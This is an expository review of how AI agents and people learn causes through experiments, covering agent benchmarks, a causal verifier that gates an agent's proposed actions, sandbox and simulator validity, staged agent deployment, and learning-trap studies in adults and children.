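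The first test was whether an agent could interpret evidence that someone else had collected. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, was given the results of a controlled experiment on every candidate cause and named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. When the experiments did not hold the other variables fixed, it succeeded in 9 of 15. With so few tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (treating the two groups as independent). The high score with controlled experiments is consistent with *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), in which most models reasoned soundly about causal structures they already knew. For example, if a crash had two possible causes and one turned out to be present, they lowered the probability of the other.

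Across all 13 models, Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of errors to experimental design, meaning that the agent answered before it had collected the evidence to support its answer. Usually it had never tested the relevant variable, or had tested it without holding the others fixed. Sonnet 4.6 ran no controlled experiments in 15 tasks even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect.

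The 94.5% depends partly on the paper's definition of "never tested", which includes any variable that an agent reached a wrong conclusion about by analysing observations. Even a misread regression therefore counts as a failure of design. Some of these errors also involve indirect causes rather than mere correlates. Cache size affects response time through memory use, for example, so an agent that only wants faster responses loses little by calling it a direct cause. The extra failures with uncontrolled evidence were probably of this harmless kind. The untested variables are more worrying because the agent has only correlations to go on.

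### More permission, same habits

With a small budget and no extra tools, the agent found exactly the right causes in 17% of tasks. With 125 times the budget, it succeeded in 78%. It ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of tasks at the largest budget and in none at smaller budgets, whereas a model that experiments by habit runs about nine controlled experiments per task. The agent used the larger budget mostly to run more uncontrolled tests. As the budget grew, the share of errors caused by never testing a variable fell from 90% to zero, while the share caused by uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors remained at the largest budget.

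Limiting how much data the agent could buy at once worked better than giving it a larger allowance. When Liu and colleagues imposed this cap, the agent's success rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of tasks with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. An adequate experiment needed a median of 6.6 cases, by the kind of calculation used for the restart trial, and success peaked at a cap of 7. The agent had been choosing its sample sizes badly, and the cap in effect set them. A safety rule that limits the size of each experiment could therefore help an unskilled agent learn more, provided that the rule leaves the total budget unchanged.

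Written instructions also helped. Three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted ran 2.7 to 4.5 per task after receiving a five-step procedure, and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without the instructions. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without instructions scored only 60% and 53%, so running such experiments doesn't guarantee success. A standard statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget, which confirms that the budget was large enough. These results measure a lack of skill that the best model no longer showed on these tasks.

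Hidden causes make the problem harder. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones. An agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but saw damage reports only from the drones that survived. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with working antennas tend not to return and most survivors have broken ones. The damage reports therefore suggest that antennas need strengthening, but doing so causes more drones to be lost.

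The final designs of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, survived 68.0% of the time, compared with an optimum of 78–85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5–7% of runs earned any credit for causal reasoning in their written reports, and agents often abandoned good designs they had already found. The optimum comes from the simulator's equations, so part of the shortfall may be due to the 200-drone limit rather than poor skill. Claude Opus 4.5 is also several generations old.

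### A classical method and a random guesser

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models with an older algorithm, PC, on the same tasks. An agent receives 15 to 50 observations of four to seven variables, may run a few experiments, and submits a causal graph. PC finds links and colliders from patterns of correlation. The researchers added a simple rule to PC that selects the variable with the most links of unknown direction for each experiment.

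| Method | Submitted arrows that were right | True arrows found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with experiments | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

PC leaves a link undirected when it can't determine the direction, so it misses many arrows, but most of those it submits are correct. Sonnet 4.6 assigns directions more often, and its arrows were no more likely to be correct than random guesses. But it outperformed PC at the two levels with the least data, where PC's correlation tests are unreliable.

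Statistical tools lowered both models' scores. Agents that could compute correlations and run independence tests did so at length, then experimented less and submitted fewer arrows. In the sandbox of Liu and colleagues, similar tools raised accuracy more than a budget 125 times as large did, probably because agents there could collect many observations using little of their budget, whereas Deb and colleagues gave theirs a small fixed sample.

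Deb and colleagues warn against using their scores to judge language models. Their graphs are so dense that random guessing scores well. At the easiest level, five of the six possible pairs are linked, and random graphs scored 28%. On sparser graphs, the overall random score fell from 23.6% to 16.9%. They also tested only two models, on eight graphs per level, and plan to recalibrate the benchmark. PC's 11-point lead over the better model is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's score can't be distinguished from random guessing.

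### Tests that could prove the agent wrong

Confirmation bias is one reason agents run poor experiments. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested 11 models on a puzzle from psychology. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and then tests new triples for up to 45 turns. Suppose it sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers rising by two". If the real rule is "any rising numbers", testing 8, 10, 12 can only confirm the guess, while testing 1, 2, 3 would refute it.

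Every model chose fewer tests that contradicted its guess than tests that fitted it, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Letting a model reason at length before it answered generally raised its success rate but not its ratio, so longer reasoning helped in some other way.

Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. They prompted the models either to pick a property of their last triple and try the opposite, or to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among models that reasoned at length, average success rose from 42% to 56%. The prompts had mixed effects on models that answered immediately.

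The researchers also trained models on transcripts produced with the first prompt, so that they would test in this way without being told. The training carried over to a causal task in which the model has to find out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Giving models the prompt alone helped more on this task, and raised one model's success rate from 57% to 86%. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) led an unmodified model through phases of exploring, combining, evaluating and verifying, which improved its performance on a version of this task whose rule changes midway. Their method gave no reliable benefit when the machine responded only some of the time, as a real server would.

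The number puzzle favours tests that do not fit a model's first guess, because the hidden rules are generally broader than that guess. If the real rule were narrower, a test that fitted the guess could refute it too. The models could test whatever they liked, so the study measures their skill at choosing tests. But a safety constraint can force the same one-sided testing on an agent that has no bias. For example, an agent that believes restarts keep its server healthy, and may take only actions it expects to go well, will keep restarting the server and never learn that leaving it alone works better.

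### The same model with and without experiments

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of permission to experiment by varying it while keeping the model the same. In its simulated laboratory, an agent studies records of crystals, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and predicts the frequency of another. With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observation alone, but the causal graph it proposed scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also experiment, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its graph scored 0.80.

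The agent that could experiment knew much more about which properties affected which, but an evaluator who checked only predictions would have preferred the agent that couldn't experiment. Someone choosing between the Pong imitators by their predictions would likewise have picked the worse player.

Permission to intervene helped less when the model used it badly. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the intervention budget unused, and the failed ones ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. Making the agent check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised success on the four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the records of well-chosen interventions. Its predictions improved to 90% correct, but its causal graphs got worse. An experiment's result carries the same information whoever chose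 the experiment, so the model had the evidence it needed but lacked the skill to use it.

In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 36.1% with observation alone to 31.7% with experiments, perhaps because it misread the new data and replaced correct guesses. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) also found that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own interventions. Banning experiments does little harm to an agent that wasn't learning much from them.

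### A verifier that can call for an experiment

*CIVeX* takes the causal judgement away from the language model. The model proposes an action, and a separate program decides what happens to it, using four rules:

- If the action only reads or computes something, run it. If it is malformed or forbidden, reject it.
- Otherwise, check whether a causal graph supplied in advance makes the action's effect identifiable from the log.
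- If it does, estimate the effect. Execute the action if the low end of the estimate is at least zero and the cost is within a set limit, and reject it if not.
- If the effect is not identifiable, call for an experiment, provided that the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose an agent proposes adding an index to speed up a database. In the graph, query and write volumes affect both the decision to add an index and the time saved, and the log records both volumes. After adjusting for them, the verifier estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a low end of 2.85, and approves the change. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause, the verifier would call for an experiment.

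In the server example, if the log records the load, adjusting for it gives an effect of −10 percentage points, and the verifier rejects the restart. If nobody recorded the load but the graph shows a hidden cause, the effect is not identifiable. The fourth rule then lets the agent begin the coin-toss trial, which the approval rule alone would block.

Two propositions support the design. The first follows almost directly from the definition of a trap, which is a harmful action that looks beneficial in the log. A gate that approves whatever looks beneficial will approve every trap, so if 20 in every 100 proposals are traps, at least 20 in every 100 will cause harm.

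The second is the 5% guarantee described earlier, which also requires the log to have overlap and yield valid intervals. The guarantee holds because the verifier approves a harmful action only if the low end of its interval lies above the true effect, which happens at most 5% of the time when the interval is valid. The share of approved actions that do harm can still be much higher than 5%. If 900 of 1,000 proposals are slightly harmful and 100 are clearly good, the verifier might approve 45 of the harmful ones and all the good ones, so nearly a third of the approved actions would be harmful.

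The main test has 1,890 invented cases. Any hidden cause is weak in the moderate cases, but in the adverse cases it is strong enough to make harmful actions look good and vice versa.

| Method | Moderate: score | Moderate: harmful approvals | Adverse: score | Adverse: harmful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 | 0% |
| *CIVeX* | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 | 0% |
| The same, without experiments | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |
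| Claude Opus 4.7 as verifier | 2.28 | 0.2% | 1.65 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier | 2.08 | 2.3% | 1.82 | 1.0% |
| PolicyGate, which ignores the graph | 2.90 | 0% | −0.27 | 28.3% |
| Always abstaining | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |

A gate that approves nothing scores well above zero, because refusing a harmful action adds the full value of the harm avoided, while failing to approve a good action subtracts only 30% of the action's value. In the adverse cases, about 1.4 of the verifier's 2.23 points come from refusing harmful actions, and the gate that approves nothing gets those points too. The verifier scored higher than that gate in all 20 combinations of weights tested.

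The third row is the clearest measurement in this literature of the effect of permission to experiment. It keeps the same program, graph and log, and removes only the experiments. The score falls a little in the moderate cases. In the adverse cases, the verifier can no longer approve any action, so it scores the same as a gate that always abstains. It doesn't act on correlates, because it detects that the effect is not identifiable, but it also misses every beneficial action.

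The two Claude models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Opus 4.7 did nearly as well as the program in the moderate cases. In the adverse cases, it approved no harmful actions but abstained in 35% of the cases that the program resolved with an experiment. Sonnet 4.6 was less cautious and approved some harmful actions. Both models fell short because they were less skilled than the program, since neither had less permission.

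### What the verifier's score depends on

The guarantee requires a correct graph, and the most dangerous mistake is to leave out a hidden cause. If both the log and the graph omit load, the verifier estimates that restarts raise health by 14 points, with a low end of about 9, and approves a restart every hour. The paper tests only graphs that are wrong in the cautious direction. It relabels recorded confounders as hidden, which makes the verifier less certain of effects that it could have estimated. Harmful approvals stayed at zero, and correct approvals fell from 32.4% of cases to 17.9%. The paper does not test how many harmful actions the verifier would approve if a real hidden cause were removed from the graph. The main test also gave the verifier only one graph per case, so it did not test the rule for weighing several graphs.

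The adverse cases were designed to mislead. PolicyGate was right in only 24% of them, so a gate that always did the opposite of its advice would have been right in 76% without any causal information, not far below the verifier's 84.9%. These cases show the effect a strong confounder can have, but not how often an agent would encounter one in practice. In the moderate cases, PolicyGate scored as well as a gate with perfect knowledge, while the verifier lost about a fifth of the available score by being cautious. *CIVeX* also reports a test on real logs from an online service that had chosen its actions at random. The verifier approved almost exactly as many good actions as a gate with perfect knowledge would have, but random choice removes confounding, so there was none for the verifier to detect.

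The follow-up experiment is idealised too. When the verifier requests one, the simulator supplies a complete dataset in which the action was assigned at random, and a graph without the hidden cause. This simulated trial takes no time and does no harm, whereas the restart trial would take a month and do some harm. The fourth rule compares the harm from a single action with the limit, so it could approve each of the 350 restarts without adding up their harm. If the action itself is forbidden, the effect might still be z-identifiable from an experiment on another variable, such as the prompts to the engineers, but the verifier doesn't search for such an experiment.

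## Testing interventions in a sandbox

A sandbox is a simulator or an isolated copy of a system, where an agent can run experiments that its operators forbid on the real system. Mistakes there do little harm. If a restart destroys the data on a test server, someone can reload it and the agent can try again. But the agent learns only how the sandbox responds to its actions, and the real system may respond differently.

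### Three ways to build one

People build simulators by hand from what they know about a system. The short program that draws a load, decides on a restart and then sets the server's health is a tiny example, the simulated investigations in *Causal Discovery Bench* are larger, and physics engines for robots are larger still. These simulators contain only the mechanisms their designers thought of, and they take a lot of work to build. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) note that making simulated images match a robot's real cameras can take months, and that soft objects and people are hard to simulate.

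A learned simulator is a model that is fitted to records of the real system and predicts what will follow each action. It can reproduce behaviour that nobody knows how to program, but it can also reproduce misleading correlations in the records.

A working copy is a second instance of the real system, such as the same software on a spare server. It keeps mechanisms that nobody has written down, including bugs. Its surroundings usually differ, because test traffic is lighter or more regular than real customers' traffic. To serve as a sandbox, the copy also has to be completely isolated, so that it can't, for example, email customers or write to the live database.

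### Why a learned simulator can repeat the log's mistake

Suppose engineers fit a simulator to the server log that omits load. In the simulator, the server stays healthy 72% of the time after a restart and 58% of the time without one. An agent runs the coin-toss trial there for a million simulated hours and finds, with great precision, that restarts raise the chance of staying healthy by 14 percentage points, although on the real server they lower it by 10 points.

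The coin does randomise the simulated restarts. But the simulator calculates health from frequencies that already mix the effect of a restart with the effect of low load, so further experiments only measure the wrong number more exactly. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write such a model as

P(x′ | x, u) = Σ_z P(x′ | x, z, u) · P(z | x, u)

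x is the recorded state, u the action, x′ the next state and z the hidden context, such as load. The error comes from the last factor, as it did in the server log, because its weights depend on which action the expert chose.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos partly fix this using proxies, recorded variables that carry enough information about the hidden context. Their method corrects the simulator's rewards but not its predictions of the next state, which still average over the contexts in which the expert took each action.

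A simulator can also go wrong because the old policy influenced the recordings it replays. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian et al., 2022) studies this problem in video streaming, where an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of video. Engineers often test a new algorithm by replaying download speeds recorded under an old one. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so small files tend to download more slowly per megabit. Suppose the old algorithm requested small files, which downloaded at 4 megabits per second, while a 16-megabit file would have downloaded at 8. The replay predicts that the larger file will take four seconds, when it would take two.

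The data for CausalSim came from Puffer, a streaming service that had randomly assigned more than 230,000 sessions to one of five algorithms. Random assignment gives every algorithm the same mix of network conditions. CausalSim estimates the hidden conditions so that their mix is also the same for every algorithm, then uses these estimates to predict the speed a different choice would have achieved.

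CausalSim's errors in predicting how often video would stall were at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for a replay simulator designed by experts and 29% to 187% for an ordinary learned simulator. Alomar and colleagues also used CausalSim to tune an algorithm, then tested it on real viewers. The experts' simulator had predicted that the tuned algorithm would cause 1.34 times as many stalls as a standard one, but in the live test it caused 0.7 times as many.

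A limited experiment on the real system can therefore make a simulator useful for testing untried algorithms, but an agent with only a confounded log has no such experiment to learn from.

### Checking a simulator against the log

Engineers often check a simulator by comparing its output with real records, but for the server this would lead them to choose the wrong simulator. One that predicts 72% health after a restart matches the log exactly, while a correct one predicts 60% and differs from the log by 12 points.

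Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a simulator interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real system's would. They show that a log can't prove a simulator correct in this sense without further assumptions, such as that the log records every confounder. But a log can prove a simulator wrong. The server log implies that the health rate under hourly restarts is between 36% and 86%, whatever the hidden causes, so a simulator that predicts 90% must be wrong. The log can't rule out a simulator that predicts 60% or one that predicts 72%.

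If four restarts in a row each had an independent 50% chance, the interval would be 94 points wide and would rule out almost nothing. Cornish and colleagues narrow their intervals by also conditioning on what happened between actions, since people in the same situation often choose the same next step.

They tested Pulse, a hand-built simulator of human physiology, on the first four hours of intensive care for sepsis. They used 583 patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses and another 11,094 patients to test them. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that Pulse was wrong about 10 of 14 physiological quantities. For example, it underestimated skin temperature and overestimated blood sodium. Its developers can use these results to fix it, but Pulse may also be wrong about the other four quantities.

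### Which sandbox results carry over

Even a perfect experiment in a sandbox only measures effects in the sandbox, which may differ from those in the target, the system where the agent will act. Bareinboim and Pearl developed the theory of transportability to determine when sandbox results can be applied to the target. The method starts with a causal graph that both systems share and adds a marker with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. A variable without a marker is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. An effect is transportable if it can be computed for the target from experiments in the sandbox and observations of both systems.

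*Causal Transportability with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. The only marker points to age, so the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age. Doctors can therefore calculate the average gain in New York from the ages of its residents, without running a trial there. They weight the gain at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, just as the earlier data-centre example weighted the effect of restarts by temperature. If the treatment raises recovery by 20 points in younger people and 5 points in older ones, and 40% of New Yorkers are younger, the average gain there is 11 points.

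An agent could use a test server in the same way. It would measure the effect of restarts there at each level of load, then watch the real server's load for a few weeks, which a ban on restarts still allows. If the test traffic never reaches high load, the agent will have no results to apply to the real server's hours of high load.

Sometimes no formula can convert a sandbox result into a prediction for the real system. Bareinboim and Pearl's smallest example has an action, an outcome and a marker indicating that the outcome's mechanism may differ between the two settings. The transfer can fail if a hidden cause also affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose restarts lower health by 10 points on the test server, but the real server runs newer software that may react differently. The real server's log omits load and shows 72% health with restarts and 58% without. The new software may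 behave like the old, with restarts looking helpful only because they happened when load was low. Or load may no longer matter, and restarts may now raise health by 14 points. Both cases would produce the same sandbox results and the same log, so no calculation from them can determine which is true.

The agent is stuck only because the sandbox runs different software and the log doesn't record load. The sandbox result would carry over if the software were the same, and if the log recorded load, the agent could adjust for it and get the answer without a sandbox.

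This approach depends on someone marking every difference between the sandbox and actual use. Designers can't mark differences they don't know about, and Liao and colleagues point out that simulators and laboratories may omit mechanisms that matter in use, such as rare disturbances, hardware faults and complicated human behaviour.

### When the sandbox allows only some experiments

Sandboxes have limits too. Bareinboim and Pearl call an effect z-transportable if we can compute it for the target by combining the observations with sandbox experiments on a permitted set of variables Z.

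Take the earlier example in which researchers assign diets to learn how cholesterol affects heart disease, and suppose that two cities differ only in what people choose to eat. Assigning diets removes the influence of that choice, so the result from one city applies unchanged in the other (marked with an asterisk):

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(z))

Now suppose that cholesterol causes heart disease only by narrowing the arteries (W), and that the cities also differ in how strongly it does so. If no hidden cause affects the arteries, the formula becomes

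P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, do(z)) · P*(w | x, z)

Suppose the diet experiment shows heart disease in 40% of people with narrowed arteries and 10% of people without them. In the first city, half the people with high cholesterol and a quarter of the rest have narrowed arteries, so high cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease by 7.5 percentage points. In the second city, observation alone shows that 30% of people with high cholesterol and 20% of the rest have narrowed arteries, so the increase is only 3 points.

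An effect found through the permitted sandbox experiments may still not carry over outside the sandbox. Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that finds a formula for transferring the effect whenever one exists. *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables* (Lee and Honavar, 2013) independently solves the same problem, including cases where the agent can experiment on some of the action variables.

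### How well robot simulators predict reality

Paired trials directly measure the gap between a simulator and the real world by repeating the same test in both. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each. Robots earned partial credit for grasping an object and full credit for also placing it correctly. The results below are averages over repeated samples of 60 pairs.

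| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 24.6% | 18.8% | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General, four starting positions | 82.5% | 82.0% | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General, three easier positions | 98.3% | 93.2% | −0.05 | None |

The last column comes from a method that uses the pairs to correct a large number of simulated trials. In the first row, 700 further simulated objects gave an average score of 17.4%. In the pairs, the simulator scored 5.8 points too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 23.2%. The method saves real trials only if the gap between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. In the third row, the gap varied about twice as much as the real scores, so the simulator didn't help, even though its average was only five points off.

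Other studies test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking tasks and 752 real ones, with less certain results for opening and closing things. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator ranked eight policies much as real trials had, and the match improved with more simulated trials. But a high correlation doesn't mean the simulated success rates are accurate. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would correlate perfectly with reality but be useless for checking a safety limit.

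Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come closest to testing causal effects. They changed one feature of a scene at a time, such as the background or the object to pick up, and used a learned video simulator to predict the robot's success. They then rebuilt the scenes with real props. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects would reduce success the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were always too low.

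The same simulator revealed dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Both happened again with real props. Testing in simulation can find hazards but can't show that none remain, especially since these simulated episodes lasted eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking a simulator's accuracy with paired measurements in simulation and the real world. Realistic images are a poor guide to accuracy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that most results for robot agents that write code still come from simulation alone.

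### Simulated people

Simulating people is harder. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, using the same customer-service agent throughout. They grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with people. The average gap was about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for HumanLike-7B, a model trained specially for this kind of role. Between separate groups of people, the gap in the agent's success rate was about 8 points.

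The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models did not reliably play customers more realistically. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

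An agent might learn from such customers that one long question works better than several short ones, and then find that real customers don't answer long questions. In transportability terms, the marker points to the customer's reply, which lies between the agent's action and the outcome.

Researchers also build "digital twins" of particular people by giving a language model their answers to hundreds of questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with such twins, which could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they represented. Twins may therefore help an agent choose one action for everybody, but they are a poor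 basis for tailoring actions to individuals.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Sandbox results may not carry over to the real system, so operators can give an agent control of it gradually. Suppose a company has 100 servers like the one in the example, and its agent has learned from a confounded simulator to restart each one hourly.

At first the agent only records what it would do while the engineers make the decisions. This stage can show whether the agent works with real inputs, how often it disagrees with the engineers, and how common each level of load is, but not what the agent's actions would cause. The agent agrees with the engineers whenever they restart a server, and servers stay healthy in 72% of those hours, compared with 65% overall. The operators might conclude that the agent is better than the engineers, but if it acted, servers would stay healthy in only 60% of hours. An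 agent that never restarted anything would look worse, because servers stay healthy in 58% of the hours when it would agree with the engineers. If it acted, the rate would be 70%.

The disagreements are still useful if the operators ask the engineers for their reasons, because the answers may reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. This stage does little harm unless the engineers see the agent's suggestions and start following them.

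Next, the agent controls a small random share, such as five servers chosen afresh each hour. Comparing these with the others answers a causal question: what happens to a server's health if the agent decides instead of the engineers? To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 65% to 60%, the operators need about 790 server-hours under the agent, or roughly a week. The trial causes about 40 extra unhealthy hours. To learn the effect of a restart itself, they would have to randomise restarts within that share. (Operators of a working plant can do something similar by making small random changes to its settings within fixed limits.)

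A trial of this size can easily miss rare disasters. If none occurs in 790 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 260 hours, at 95% confidence. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only an 8% chance of appearing in the trial, but would happen about seven times a month across all 100 servers.

Expanding the share tests whether the effect stays the same when the agent controls more of the system. If a restarting server's traffic moves to the others, restarting five of 100 servers at once adds about 5% to the load on each of the rest, while restarting 50 doubles it. The small trial would miss this harm, and its comparison group would also take on some of the extra load.

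The operators should therefore give the agent more servers in steps and leave some randomly chosen servers with the engineers, so that they don't mistake a busy month for an effect of the agent. Where servers share traffic, the operators would do better to randomise whole groups of servers that don't share traffic with each other. Limiting the agent to some of the servers limits the damage only if its mistakes don't affect the rest. If a restart corrupted a database used by all 100 servers, it would do as much harm in the first week as after full release.

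## Experiments with people

People often explore too little even when nobody forbids them to. Psychologists study this with a task in which a person decides whether to approach or avoid each of a series of objects. Approaching an object brings a gain or a loss and shows whether it is harmful, while avoiding it brings no gain or loss and gives no information. Someone who wrongly believes that an object is harmful may therefore keep avoiding it and never find out. This is called a learning trap, a false belief that lasts because it makes the learner avoid the evidence against it.

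### How a wrong rule sustains itself

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, asked people to play beekeepers. The bees varied in four features, such as body pattern and antennae, which gave 16 varieties. Only bees with a certain combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous. People earned 1 point for harvesting from a friendly bee and lost 3 for harvesting from a dangerous one.

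Suppose a spotted bee with antennae stings a player, who concludes that all spotted bees sting. The player then avoids the eight spotted varieties and harvests from the eight striped ones, which are all friendly. This earns 8 points for every 16 bees, while the correct rule would earn 12. But no bee stings the player again, so nothing suggests that the rule is wrong. If the player has never tried a spotted bee without antennae, spots have predicted danger perfectly so far, and the player now avoids the only bees that could show that some spotted bees are friendly.

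Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that about 20% of players learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule and were typically convinced they had mastered the task. The correct rule was not too hard to learn, because most players found it when the game also showed them what each bee they avoided would have done, as Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) report in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*

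Players can also come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which players estimated what share of beehives had dangerous bees. The true figure was 25%. Players who saw every result estimated 28% on average, and those who saw results only for the bees they approached estimated 36%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

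Bad luck early in the game makes the trap more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) controlled the order in which the bees appeared. With a random order, 21% of players ended up using a one-feature rule. The share rose to 43% when a dangerous bee appeared before players had met every friendly kind. When players saw the result for every bee, it was 8% or less in any order.

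More practice does not seem to help people escape. In one of the experiments by Budiono and colleagues, none of 19 trapped players found the correct rule in another 64 turns alone. Of another 25 trapped players, who could see the choices but not the results of a partner following the correct rule, a third escaped. A partner who followed the other one-feature rule made little difference, even though they approached exactly the friendly bees that the trapped player was avoiding. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, attributes much of the failure to escape with a partner to the difficulty of working out the partner's rule from their choices. A mentor trying to free a trapped learner should therefore probably explain the rule as well as demonstrate it.

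### Children and adults

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, tested whether children fall into the same trap. They used 16 wooden blocks with spots or stripes in black or white. Three of these four kinds of block were "zaffs", and the fourth, for example the blocks with white stripes, was not. Putting a zaff on a machine earned one star or sticker, and putting any other block on it lost two.

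In Study 1, 10% of the 42 adults held the correct two-feature rule after 16 turns, and 69% held a one-feature rule such as "striped blocks aren't zaffs". In Study 2, 70% of the 64 children aged 4 to 7 who were analysed held the correct rule.

That comparison is biased in the children's favour. Liquin and Gopnik excluded another 31 children because their final answers contradicted what the machine had shown them, but did not apply this test to the adults. A child who held the correct rule would always have passed, so all 31 must have given wrong answers. Including them lowers the children's share to about 47%, still far above 10%. The children in Study 2 also didn't know whether they could keep their stickers, so losing some may have mattered less to them.

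Study 3 corrected both problems. It applied the same exclusion criteria to 64 new children and 45 new adults, and the children knew they would keep what they won. The odds of holding the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for 4- and 5-year-olds as for adults, and about three times as high for 6- and 7-year-olds. However, the children could still see the blocks they had tested sorted in front of them, while the adults, who played online, had to remember the results. The children's advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers asked about blocks of a new colour.

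On the first four turns of Study 3, players also guessed whether each block was a zaff, after deciding whether to test it but before seeing the result. Children and adults made similar guesses. They differed in what they did when they expected a loss:

| Age | Chance of testing a block they expected to win from | Chance of testing a block they expected to lose from |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 99% | 76% |
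| 6–7 | 99% | 29% |
| Adults | Almost 100% | 6% |

Nearly all the children had correctly said beforehand that they would lose two stickers for a block that wasn't a zaff. Players who tested more blocks were more likely to learn the correct rule, and among players who tested the same number, age made no detectable difference. The helpful tests were those of the two kinds of zaff that shared a colour or a pattern with the bad kind.

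### Swapping the evidence

These results could also be explained by a preference for two-feature rules, which may lead children both to test more blocks and to give the right answer. Study 4, with 64 children aged 4 and 5 and 70 adults, ruled out much of this possibility by not letting the players choose their tests. Half of each age group saw the machine's response to all four kinds of block, as a typical child in the earlier studies would have. The other half saw its response to only three kinds, as many adults would have. The missing kind was a zaff that shared one feature with the bad blocks.

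| | Saw all four kinds | Saw three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the correct rule | 59% | 16% |
| Adults with the correct rule | 43% | 6% |
| Children with a one-feature rule | 19% | 62% |
| Adults with a one-feature rule | 29% | 77% |

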